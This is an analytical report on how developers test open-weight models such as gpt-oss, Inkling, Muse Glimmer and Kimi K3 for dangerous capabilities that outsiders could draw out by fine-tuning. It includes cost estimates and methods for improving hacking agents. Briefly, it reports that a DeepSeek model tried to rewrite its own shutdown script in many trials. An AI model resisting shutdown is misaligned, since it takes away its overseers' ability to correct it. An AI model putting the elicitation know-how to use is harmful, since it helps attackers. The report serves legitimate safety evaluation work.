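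Three of the six concern ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. At the time, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, so METR reasoned that a model's ProtocolQA score might decide whether OpenAI rated it High. The advice affected the training. Wallace and colleagues trace the inserted-error data to their own early experiments, but METR had asked for data of that kind. Even with this data, gpt-oss remained below the experts.

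Some of the other responses do less than the word "implemented" implies. METR asked about low-resource attackers, and Wallace and colleagues answered with an attacker who has a seven-figure compute budget, which is small only by the standards of a company like OpenAI. On the computation plots, however, METR gives OpenAI too little credit. It counts such a plot for only one evaluation, in biology, but the paper also plots how scores on security challenges change with more attempts.

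### Eight, nine or eleven

In its table of results, METR credits OpenAI with implementing eight of the 17 recommendations and partly addressing a ninth, the one about criteria. OpenAI did best on elicitation, where it implemented five of seven recommendations, but it implemented only two of the six for additional evaluations. Elsewhere, METR writes that OpenAI had indicated in the model card that it incorporated nine.

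The card contains no such count. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations that the three reviewers made together, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. METR may have mistaken this nine for a count of its own items. Or it may have used OpenAI's list of adopted advice, which shows the item on criteria as done, and so counted nine instead of eight and a partial.

The totals still don't match. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent. Subtracting METR's 17, six of them urgent, leaves SecureBio and Kang with five recommendations but six urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI must have merged, dropped or relabelled something. It may have left out METR's one suggestion about safeguards, a subject that an earlier version of the guidelines had allowed. The discrepancy is small, but the three-quarters success rate on urgent advice is OpenAI's own figure,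 not METR's.

OpenAI lists three urgent recommendations that it declined, but doesn't say who made them. None matches METR's six, so they presumably came from SecureBio or Kang.

One recommendation was to apply best-of-N scaffolding, in which the model produces several candidates and the best one counts, to every evaluation. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in part and expected little from full reruns. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused because no other test gave the same safety signal. This mattered because without ProtocolQA, o3 would have exceeded every expert baseline in the original set of four.

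The third proposal was about attackers who can use both open and closed models. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to calculate a combined score, using an open model's answer wherever a closed model refuses. OpenAI answered that this would reveal little, because closed models hardly ever refuse its harmless stand-in tasks, apart from the long-form biology questions. That is probably correct, but it also means that these tasks cannot measure one of the main attractions of an open model for an attacker, which is that it will answer when a closed model won't.

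### The unpublished line for High

METR asked what would make a model High, for example which expert baselines it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning they were fixed before the tests. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

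The two answers are compatible if the thresholds only inform a judgement that people make, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can be read that way. In it, OpenAI promises measurable thresholds, but the passage METR quotes leaves the final determination to holistic judgement. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the document doesn't give details of the capability evaluations. The nearest OpenAI comes to publishing a numerical threshold is in the model card, where it calls the 36.4% expert score on TroubleshootingBench an indicative threshold. It does not explain whether a model would have to pass that mark alone, or the other baselines as well, to count as High.

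If a model must beat the experts on every biology test to count as High, gpt-oss is clearly below that threshold, because it fell short of both protocol baselines. If beating them on most of the tests is enough, o3 might also count as High, and a comparison that treats o3 as safely below High would be unsound.

OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench during the review, on the reviewers' advice. Outsiders cannot tell whether it set the threshold at the 80th percentile of experts before or after it saw how o3 scored. METR recognises that new benchmarks make fixed thresholds awkward, so it suggests a compromise in which developers give updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. This would take OpenAI very little effort, and disclosing the thresholds seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

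A year later, OpenAI was still deciding in much the same way. In August 2026, it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity for an upcoming model. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. In the breach, OpenAI's own test agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

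### What a second team would lack

The reviewers did not train the model, so the remaining check would be for someone else to repeat the experiment. This is easier than for a closed model because the gpt-oss weights are public, but most of the other things needed to repeat it are unavailable.

| Ingredient | What OpenAI disclosed | What a second team would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A near-final version of gpt-oss-120b | That version, though the released one is similar in capability |
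| Training software | It was the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models | The software |
| Biology tasks | Four public sources by name; short descriptions of the rest | The internal question sets, the browsing tasks and the altered protocols |
| Security tasks | The number of challenges, their subjects and some of the competitions | The exact list, and the list of blocked websites |
| Settings | A general outline of the method | The learning rate, the number of steps and the compute |
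| Grading | The kinds of questions and graders | The private questions, and the early version of o1-preview that graded long answers |
| Outcome | Test scores | The trained weights |

Among OpenAI's responses to the reviewers, the model card says that the researchers who ran the fine-tuning consulted colleagues about the best settings and changed them where necessary. This was sensible, but a second team without those colleagues would have to search for good settings itself. The caption to the paper's curve of biology scores during training describes the horizontal axis only as linear in the number of steps, so the curve shows the shape of the improvement but not how much training it took.

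Wallace and colleagues say they left out so much detail because a published procedure for making a model dangerous could help people who want to do that. They believe the benefits of transparency outweigh this concern because they share only high-level details and do not release the trained weights.

There are strong reasons to keep the weights secret, as well as the biology data that took experts to assemble, but weaker reasons to withhold the rest. The security challenges come from public competitions, so an attacker would learn little from a list of their names. An attacker could use the total GPU-hours and the number of steps to estimate roughly how much compute to plan for, but withholding those figures now protects less because other developers have since published complete recipes for training agents from open weights.

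Secrecy about training is an especially serious problem when a test finds no danger. A model that breaks into a test network is convincing evidence however the developer trained it, but a failure may only reflect weak training, which readers can't rule out without the details.

Missing details also leave scientific disagreements unresolved. Several groups have found that removing dangerous biology from the training text greatly reduces what a model knows about it, whereas OpenAI found little effect from its own filtering. Casper and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the groups filtered differently, but they point out that precise comparison is difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. They also find tests that involve further training hard to compare or trust, because the field has no standard procedure, results are sensitive to the settings,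 and researchers measure the size of an attack in tokens, steps, compute or effort.

### Why a faithful copy could come out differently

Even if OpenAI published everything in the right-hand column of the table, a second team could get a different result, because chance affects a training run at many points.

The training software chooses tasks at random, and the model chooses its actions partly at random. A number called the seed determines the sequence of these choices. Take ten hard challenges, each of which the model solves in 1% of attempts. A run that makes eight attempts at each will make 80 attempts in all, and the chance that every one fails is

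0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45%

In the 45% of runs where no attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from these ten challenges. In the other 55%, at least one attempt succeeds, and a single success in a group of eight attempts has a strong effect on the weights. It makes further successes more likely, and each of those gives the model more to learn from. Two teams using the same instructions but different seeds could therefore end up with noticeably different models.

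Using the same random seed makes a run only partly repeatable. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can make the model choose a different word. In an agent's rollout, that word may change a command, which can leave the machine in a different state for every later step.

The environments also add variation. gpt-oss often misjudged how long its tools would take, so a slower server would turn some of its successes into timeouts. Its browser searched the live web, which changes from month to month. Scorers also make mistakes, which do the most harm on hard tasks. If the model truly solves a task in 1% of attempts and the scorer wrongly passes 1% of the failures, about half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. Training then reinforces the behavior behind those wrong attempts about as strongly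 as the skill it was meant to teach.

The final test brings in chance again. If a model answers a proportion p of all possible questions of some kind correctly, its score on a random sample of n such questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Wallace and colleagues scored models on 52 questions from TroubleshootingBench. For a model with a true rate of 40%, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points, so its score could easily fall between 27% and 53%. With the same true rate, the range on ProtocolQA's 108 questions is about 31% to 49%. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both answer the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones. Halving an interval requires four times as many questions, which experts have to write.

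None of the paper's error bars account for randomness in training. The resampling that Wallace and colleagues used captures some of the noise in testing, but not the variation between training runs. They don't report repeating either run with a different seed, so the size of that variation is unknown for gpt-oss.

In household-task experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing only the hints shifted the final success rate by about 15 points. This gap came from a deliberate choice, not the random seed, but a summary such as "we trained the model with hints" would describe both runs.

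An attacker can train several times and keep the best model, so a worst-case test should estimate the best of several runs rather than the average run. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ between runs, the best of three runs will on average be 0.85σ above the mean, and the best of five 1.16σ above it. If σ were three percentage points, the best of five would beat the average run by about 3.5 points, more than o3's three-point lead over the trained gpt-oss on professional security challenges. The real advantage would be smaller because the attacker would have to divide the budget among the five runs, but OpenAI's single run isn't enough to estimate how much smaller.

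### What a repeatable report would contain

No agreed format exists for reporting such runs, but the gaps above suggest most of what a report would include. A developer would identify the exact starting weights and describe each training task, or give only the number and type of tasks where the tasks themselves are hazardous. It would publish the learning rate, the number of steps, the attempts per task and the GPU-hours. The GPU-hours would include those used on failed settings, which are easy to leave out even though an attacker would have to use them too.

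It would also report how often a group of attempts contained both a success and a failure, since the model learns only from such groups. If that share was tiny for the 264 security challenges, the flat result came from a shortage of suitable tasks. Scores on the training challenges would help settle whether this happened. Any run produces both figures, and publishing them would reveal nothing dangerous.

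The developer would report at least three runs with different seeds, showing each run separately. It would give the success rate of a single attempt beside any score that counts the best of many. If it could afford only one run, it should say so next to the error bars. It would also set the thresholds before testing and show them to someone outside the company.

A developer can share hazardous details with a few vetted evaluators under an agreement like METR's and give them more than 14 business days. Outsiders can also test the trained weights, which costs far less than repeating the training. SecureBio did this for the biology model, but OpenAI reports no comparable outside test of the cybersecurity model.

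The most useful addition would be a check that the training method works. A developer could run its whole procedure on a model trained to hide an ability unless given a password, and report how much of the ability the procedure recovered. It could also use the planned training budget on a version of the candidate model saved before most of its agent training, and measure how close the result comes to the finished model. If the method recovers most of a gain known to be possible, its failure to improve the finished model would be much better evidence that there is little more to gain.

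## Three 2026 releases compared: Inkling, Muse Glimmer and Kimi K3

By the summer of 2026, any developer of an open-weight model could read how OpenAI had trained gpt-oss before release and try something similar. That July and August, three companies released open models that can work as agents on long tasks. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, trained its model Inkling to stop refusing harmful requests and tested the result, but went no further. Meta reports no extra training in the model card for Muse Glimmer. The British and American government institutes that tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describe none either. The table compares the three releases with gpt-oss.

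| Release | Training done as a test | Tests of hacking ability | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Anti-refusal training and capability training | Capture-the-flag challenges and five small cyber ranges | o3 and other open models |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Anti-refusal training | In-house tests, and outside tests by FAR.AI | Other open models |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | None described by the institutes | An exploit-writing benchmark and a 32-step cyber range | GLM-5.2 and closed US models |
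| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | None reported in the model card | None reported in the model card; Meta inferred the rating | Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger closed model |

### Inkling with its refusals removed

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15 and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on July 30. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post on how it decided to release them, the company accepts that refusals are not a lasting safeguard. It therefore fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its dual-use tests, which cover offensive cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tests check both what a model knows and whether it can apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The altered versions gave no new help with such tasks and performed about as well as existing open models.

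The check was worth making because a model that reliably refuses harmful requests could score near zero on a weapons test for the same reason that gpt-oss did. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model refuses such requests.

The results for the altered versions are informative only if the training worked and did no damage. Outsiders can't check this because Thinking Machines doesn't report the altered versions' scores, refusal rates before and after training, or the method and its cost. Wallace and colleagues reported both refusal rates and general science scores. The science scores matter because clumsy fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often but also make it less capable, and its low scores could then be mistaken for evidence that it is safe.

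Even perfect anti-refusal training measures only what the model can already do. Thinking Machines hypothesises that dangerous abilities don't all emerge from general intelligence, and that a developer could keep some of them out by removing particular documents from the training text. If that is right, a capable model and its helpful-only version may lack a dangerous skill only because nobody has taught it, and an outsider could then teach it. If the hypothesis is wrong and dangerous skill does come with general ability, an outsider could make the model more dangerous by training it to be a better agent on harmless tasks. The test that Thinking Machines ran would miss the added danger in both cases.

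Some evidence suggests that Inkling had room to improve as an agent. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters to Inkling's 975 billion, scores 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified against the larger model's 77.6%. It also leads by 54.4% to 45.5% on Toolathlon, which tests long tasks with many tools, though Inkling leads by 23.7% to 15.5% on a simulated banking task. Since the much smaller model is the better agent on several benchmarks, its training was probably better in some way, and Inkling was probably some distance from its limit. OpenAI had argued that gpt-oss was close to its limit.

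The company stopped at refusals even though it had the tools to go further. It sells access to Tinker, a service on which customers fine-tune models with their own data and training loops. It also knew about the gpt-oss experiments, which its post cites as an example of how fine-tuning shows the true limit of a model's capabilities in dangerous domains. But the citation appears in a list of what vetted outside researchers could do with access.

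### The outside testers, and why the company chose marginal risk

Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on model behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users about topics such as self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested.

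According to Thinking Machines, the four testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models or, "where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The company doesn't say which tester reached which of these two findings, and only the one about abilities matters much for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. It also doesn't report that any of the four trained the model or received the altered versions.

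All of these tests were meant to determine whether publishing Inkling would add material risk to what other open models already pose. The company asked this because neither model was at the frontier, equally strong or stronger ones were already available for download, and defenders already had to cope with those. The benchmarks in Inkling's model card support this, at least for general agent skill. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Inkling scores 63.8%, against 71.3% for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 and 82.7% for the Chinese open model GLM-5.2.

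Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling's image and audio abilities, customisability or accessibility might make existing dangers easier to reach, a question that could not be settled by scores alone. Inkling-Small could be a concern because a compressed version runs on a single top-end graphics processor. But Thinking Machines lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at almost the same size and with the same score on a general index of ability, so a comparable model was already available to attackers.

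The argument is persuasive for someone who will use the models as they are. It is weaker for a skilled team, which will choose the model that responds best to further training. A ranking of the models as released may not identify that model. To test this, Thinking Machines would have had to give Inkling and a rival such as GLM-5.2 the same capability training and compare their gains. OpenAI at least gave its own model such training, whereas Thinking Machines trained Inkling only to stop refusing.

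As Wallace and colleagues pointed out for gpt-oss, judging releases by marginal risk also has the drawback that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, and it promises a framework with conditions for stopping a release. Later events supported its conclusion, as Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the day after Inkling came out and published the weights later that month.

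### Muse Glimmer's inferred ratings

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, which means it learned to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. Meta built Glimmer to run agents on consumer hardware, and a compressed version fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

By Meta's reading, its policy on dangerous abilities, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, doesn't cover Glimmer because Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta rated it anyway as a precaution. In the model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, Meta rates Glimmer's risk as "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control. It inferred the last two ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, which had the same rating in both domains and is broadly more capable.

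Meta could not have inferred Glimmer's chemistry and biology rating in the same way, because the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that Muse Spark was at "high" there before safeguards. Meta therefore tested Glimmer directly. On six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, Glimmer scored roughly level with two other open models of its size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, and below Kimi K3 every time. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 37.0%, against 43.5% for Gemma 4 and 48.0% for Kimi K3. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, which is again a judgement of marginal risk. Glimmer's absolute score is more concerning, because if Meta scored the virology test in the usual way, a model that runs on a gaming computer now scores well above the expert virologists' 22.1%.

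The inference about cybersecurity holds for the two models as Meta built them. If Spark can't do something and Glimmer is weaker throughout, Glimmer can't do it either. But Spark's weights are closed, so Meta didn't have to account for outsiders fine-tuning them when it rated the model. Outsiders can fine-tune Glimmer, and Meta's measurements of Spark don't show what a fine-tuned Glimmer could do.

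Meta's own figures show how much a rating can change. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, about three months after version 1.0, and describes it as building on that version.

| Cybersecurity test, success rate of a single attempt | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Meta's selected capture-the-flag challenges | 72.0% | 89.9% |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% |
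| CyScenarioBench | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Because of these scores, Meta could no longer rule out a "high" rating in cybersecurity before safeguards. A month later, it rated Glimmer by comparison with version 1.0. Spark is much larger than Glimmer, and Meta has resources that few attackers can match, so there is no reason to expect the same jump from a fine-tuned Glimmer. But Meta had just seen one of its models exceed its earlier rating, so it had good reason to check whether training could also push Glimmer, whose weights it was giving away, past its rating.

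Meta tested a helpful-only version of Muse Spark 1.1 to get an upper bound on abilities that the finished model might refuse to show. Meta mentions no such version in the Glimmer card, although Glimmer is the model whose refusals outsiders can remove.

*Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), which Hugging Face published on the day of the release, explains what outsiders need to train the model, including with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. LoRA, a cheaper way to train, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. For LoRA with GRPO, Hugging Face recommends eight Nvidia H100 processors, four to produce rollouts and four to update the model. At the $2 an hour per processor assumed earlier for gpt-oss, eight H100s cost $384 a day. One H100 is just enough, but the run is slow. Training every weight with GRPO usually takes more than eight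 processors. Hugging Face also tried the model in a coding tool with its GRPO software and encouraged readers to train it in coding environments.

None of this makes Glimmer alarming. It scores 51.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Qwen 3.6, which is slightly smaller and was already available, scores 60.7%. An attacker looking for a small model to train had no strong reason to wait for Meta's. But Glimmer solves 76.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b a year earlier, though the two companies may not have run the test identically. OpenAI thought that older, weaker agent was worth a cybersecurity training run, and a similar run on Meta's 30-billion-parameter model would have been cheap.

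The question would be much more urgent if Meta released Muse Spark's weights. Muse Spark was Meta's first model without open weights, as The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted at its launch in April 2026. Outside developers could use version 1.1 only through an API on Meta's servers. As of August 2026, there was no sign that Meta had published the weights of either version.

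### Kimi K3 between launch and release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and said the weights would follow by July 27. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model before the weights were due and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. The assessment is based on two tests because Moonshot's hosting limited what the institutes could run.

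ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a working attack. It awards credit for each stage, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

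| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities taken to full code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The average for the US models and GLM-5.2's score of zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. This was unnecessary for Kimi K3, which attempted the attacks when asked.

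Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four closed models had done that before, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it access and tells it to. They add that the simulation has an intentional path for the attacker to find, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

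The institutes describe no training of Kimi K3, and they could hardly have done any because they had only a hosted model and about a week. That was less than the 14 business days OpenAI had allowed for acting on its reviewers' advice. Moonshot had also announced the release date before the results existed, so the assessment probably did more to warn defenders than to inform the company's decision. The institutes updated their page on August 12, after the weights were released, and still report no training.

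That single success is the most interesting result for anyone thinking about what training could add. gpt-oss had scored 0% on all five of OpenAI's cyber ranges, so training on them would have taught it nothing. If Kimi K3 succeeds in 10% of attempts, the formula given earlier says how often a group of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure:

u(0.1) = 1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸ ≈ 57%

If the true success rate is the observed one in ten, more than half the groups would be useful for training. But one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, and at the low end only 2% of groups would be useful. A trainer could also reward partial progress. The range already counts the steps each rollout completes, so a rollout that reaches step 20 could earn a higher score than one that stops at step 11, and even GLM-5.2 would have something to learn from.

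A moderately funded team could afford the rollouts. UK AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a 100-million-token attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A hundred groups of eight attempts would then cost about $37,000 with GLM-5.2 and under $1,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, before the cost of updating the weights. The environments would be the harder part, because experts build these cyber ranges by hand and a model trained on one might learn only that network.

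Kimi K3's size limits who could do this with it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Inkling, with about a third as many, already needs 2 TB of graphics memory to run at full precision. Someone with eight rented processors can train Muse Glimmer but not Kimi K3.

### Would training help Kimi K3 more than it helped gpt-oss?

Wallace and colleagues blamed weak general skills for gpt-oss's flat results, and Kimi K3 seems stronger there. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model kept track of a long attack, read the output of its tools correctly and recovered from failed attempts. The firm rates it substantially more reliable over long tasks than the open models it had tested before. On the firm's hardest set of challenges, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution. It looks like a good general agent held back by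 a lack of specialised skill, which is the opposite of OpenAI's diagnosis of gpt-oss and a better starting point for security training.

The Decoder suggests a reason for Kimi K3's low ExploitBench score. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned mainly from those outputs would have seen plenty of ordinary programming and very little exploit writing. This is the outlet's hypothesis and rests on Kratsios's accusation; the institutes don't make this claim. If it is correct, the low score reflects a gap in the training data that an outsider with suitable tasks could start to fill.

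UK AISI's earlier work on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro notes that when an attack stalls, it is unclear whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. A training run could help distinguish the two, because security exercises should help more if the model lacked hacking skill, and general agent tasks should help more if it couldn't sustain a long plan.

The same work produced an estimate that open models trail the closed frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Defenders are supposed to use this interval to prepare. UK AISI says it did not pursue specific elicitation and that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do, but it has not published a training run on these models that would show how large the underestimate is. If a few weeks of agentic reinforcement learning could raise GLM-5.2 by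 the equivalent of two months of progress, the real interval would be two to five months. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis once its weights were public, which would make the results comparable with the earlier ones but would not show how much such training could add.

### Kimi K2.5, tested after release

Researchers outside Moonshot had already fine-tuned one of its models, Kimi K2.5, that spring. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a group from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions submitted an evaluation of K2.5 on April 3, 2026. Nexairi calls K2.5 the strongest open-weight language model at the time. The group compared it with GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and found it about as capable in dual-use subjects as the two closed American models, though it refused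 far fewer requests about weapons.

The group also fine-tuned K2.5, using less than $500 of compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, that buys 250 GPU-hours, or about 31 hours on eight GPUs. The seven-figure budget in OpenAI's scenario is at least 2,000 times larger. $500 could plausibly cover removing refusals, which takes little training, but it is much too small for a serious attempt to make a model of that class a better agent. No one has published what it would cost to make K2.5 more capable.

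The evaluation has the advantage that Moonshot had no say in it. But its results came out weeks after the weights, too late for a worrying finding to prevent the model's release.

### What developers promised by the end of the year

In December 2026 DeepSeek, whose earlier models did much to popularize open weights, published a policy for deciding which future models to release with open weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the fullest English account. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open one can be released under standard procedures. One that matches or beats it needs safeguards, a test without guardrails and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model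 reaches the level of the leading closed models in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if it can document a safety margin.

DeepSeek's scheme writes marginal risk into rules and improves on the way Thinking Machines used it. A model that merely equals the best open one already gets closer scrutiny, so small advances no longer pass unquestioned. Approval for the online service doesn't carry over to the weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) also reports.

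According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's test without guardrails will involve switching off the filters that surround the model on its own servers and then repeating its tests. This imitates a person who downloads the weights and runs them unchanged. It doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model, as Thinking Machines did, or train the model further. ChinaTechNews says the test comes before any release of weights, while ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists it among the conditions for models that match or beat the best open model.

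Even this mild test can change the results. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters, compared with 12% with them. But DeepSeek first sorts models into levels, and that sorting depends on how hard it tries to bring out each model's abilities. A candidate that looks weaker than its best open rival, but would overtake it after a few hundred GPU-hours of training, would pass under the standard procedures. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models, although future model cards are to state which risks it evaluated and why it released the weights.

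Any such statement would be a change from usual practice in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by China's nine leading AI companies in recent years and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, or about 31, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The share for major releases is probably higher, because the total averages 95 models per company and so must include many minor versions. Since Casper and colleagues' survey, Inkling's developer has also reported adversarial fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, though Inkling's test was narrower. Other open models came out that autumn, and only a check of each one's documents would show whether any developer went as far as OpenAI.

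The same Bulgarian report mentions a newer approach, in which Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. The value of this depends on how much effort it takes to restore those abilities. Anti-refusal training doesn't test this, because the model isn't refusing. Before release, a developer could train the reduced model on security tasks and record how many GPU-hours it needs to match the original.

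## Two experiments on what small budgets and open contests add

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a Princeton-led group, measured how much a hacking agent improves on a fixed number of GPU-hours. It gave a hypothetical attacker 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which cost just under $36 at Amazon's rental prices. That is about $4.50 an hour, more than twice the rate assumed earlier for gpt-oss. The attacker may change the agent in any way the budget covers but gets no help from people or stronger models, so any improvement has to come from the model itself and the feedback it gets from its environment.

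### Five ways to improve an agent

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, inside a scaffold that researchers at New York University had written for capture-the-flag challenges. Most of the experiments used InterCode CTF, a public set of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high school students. Wei and colleagues dropped ten broken or unsuitable challenges, such as those whose servers had gone offline. They split the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for the final test, with a similar spread of difficulty in each.

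The table shows what they tried. A round is one action by the agent and the reply from its tools.

| Method | What changes | What 8 GPU-hours buy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing; the agent simply tries again | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| More rounds | Each attempt may last longer | 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | The model reads its failed attempt and rewrites its own instructions | Up to 15 refined attempts |
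| Self-training | The weights, through imitation of the model's own successes | One training run, with up to 3 further attempts |
| Workflow refinement | The order in which the scaffold plans, acts and uses tools | About three new versions |

An attacker can't use all of these against every target. Retries need a target that can be attacked repeatedly, such as a private copy of a program. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords may allow only one serious try, and then only a longer attempt, a better workflow or trained weights can help.

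For targets that allow retries, Wei and colleagues score the agent by pass@k, the measure that OpenAI used with k set to 12. They estimate it from k₀ recorded rollouts, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(k₀ − c, k) / C(k₀, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the agent solves a challenge in 3 of 12 rollouts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is 84%.

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the 36 test challenges in a single attempt of 20 rounds. The best result within the budget was more than 40% higher in relative terms. This raised the success rate to at least 81%, or about eight more challenges.

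Prompt refinement helped the most. After each failure, the model wrote itself a short note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, then started again. This method adds only one model call per attempt and solved more challenges than the same number of plain retries. Repeated sampling and longer attempts also helped a lot. Within a single attempt, adding rounds stopped helping after 40, and running 40 rounds took 2.53 GPU-hours.

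Self-training is closest to agentic reinforcement learning, although it was supervised. The agent attempted each of the 54 development challenges once and solved 33. Wei and colleagues split those 33 successful rollouts into 181 prompt-response pairs and fine-tuned the model on them, which took 4.3 GPU-hours, or about 16 minutes on 16 GPUs. After five passes through the data, the model did better than the original on the unseen test challenges at every number of attempts they tried. After ten passes, its answers had become more alike, and it scored lower when it had many attempts. An evaluator who picks the training length by single-attempt scores could therefore choose the wrong model to represent an attacker who retries. Wei and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a stronger method that an attacker might use, but did not run it.

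A real attacker would spend more than the $36, which leaves out the search for good settings that Wei and colleagues acknowledge self-training and workflow refinement usually require. They also picked the best configuration of each method by its score on the test challenges, which slightly inflates the result. Their error bars, like OpenAI's, don't account for chance in which challenges were chosen.

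### Why $36 went further than OpenAI's run

OpenAI's security training barely changed gpt-oss's score, although OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. The two results measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI made a serious mistake.

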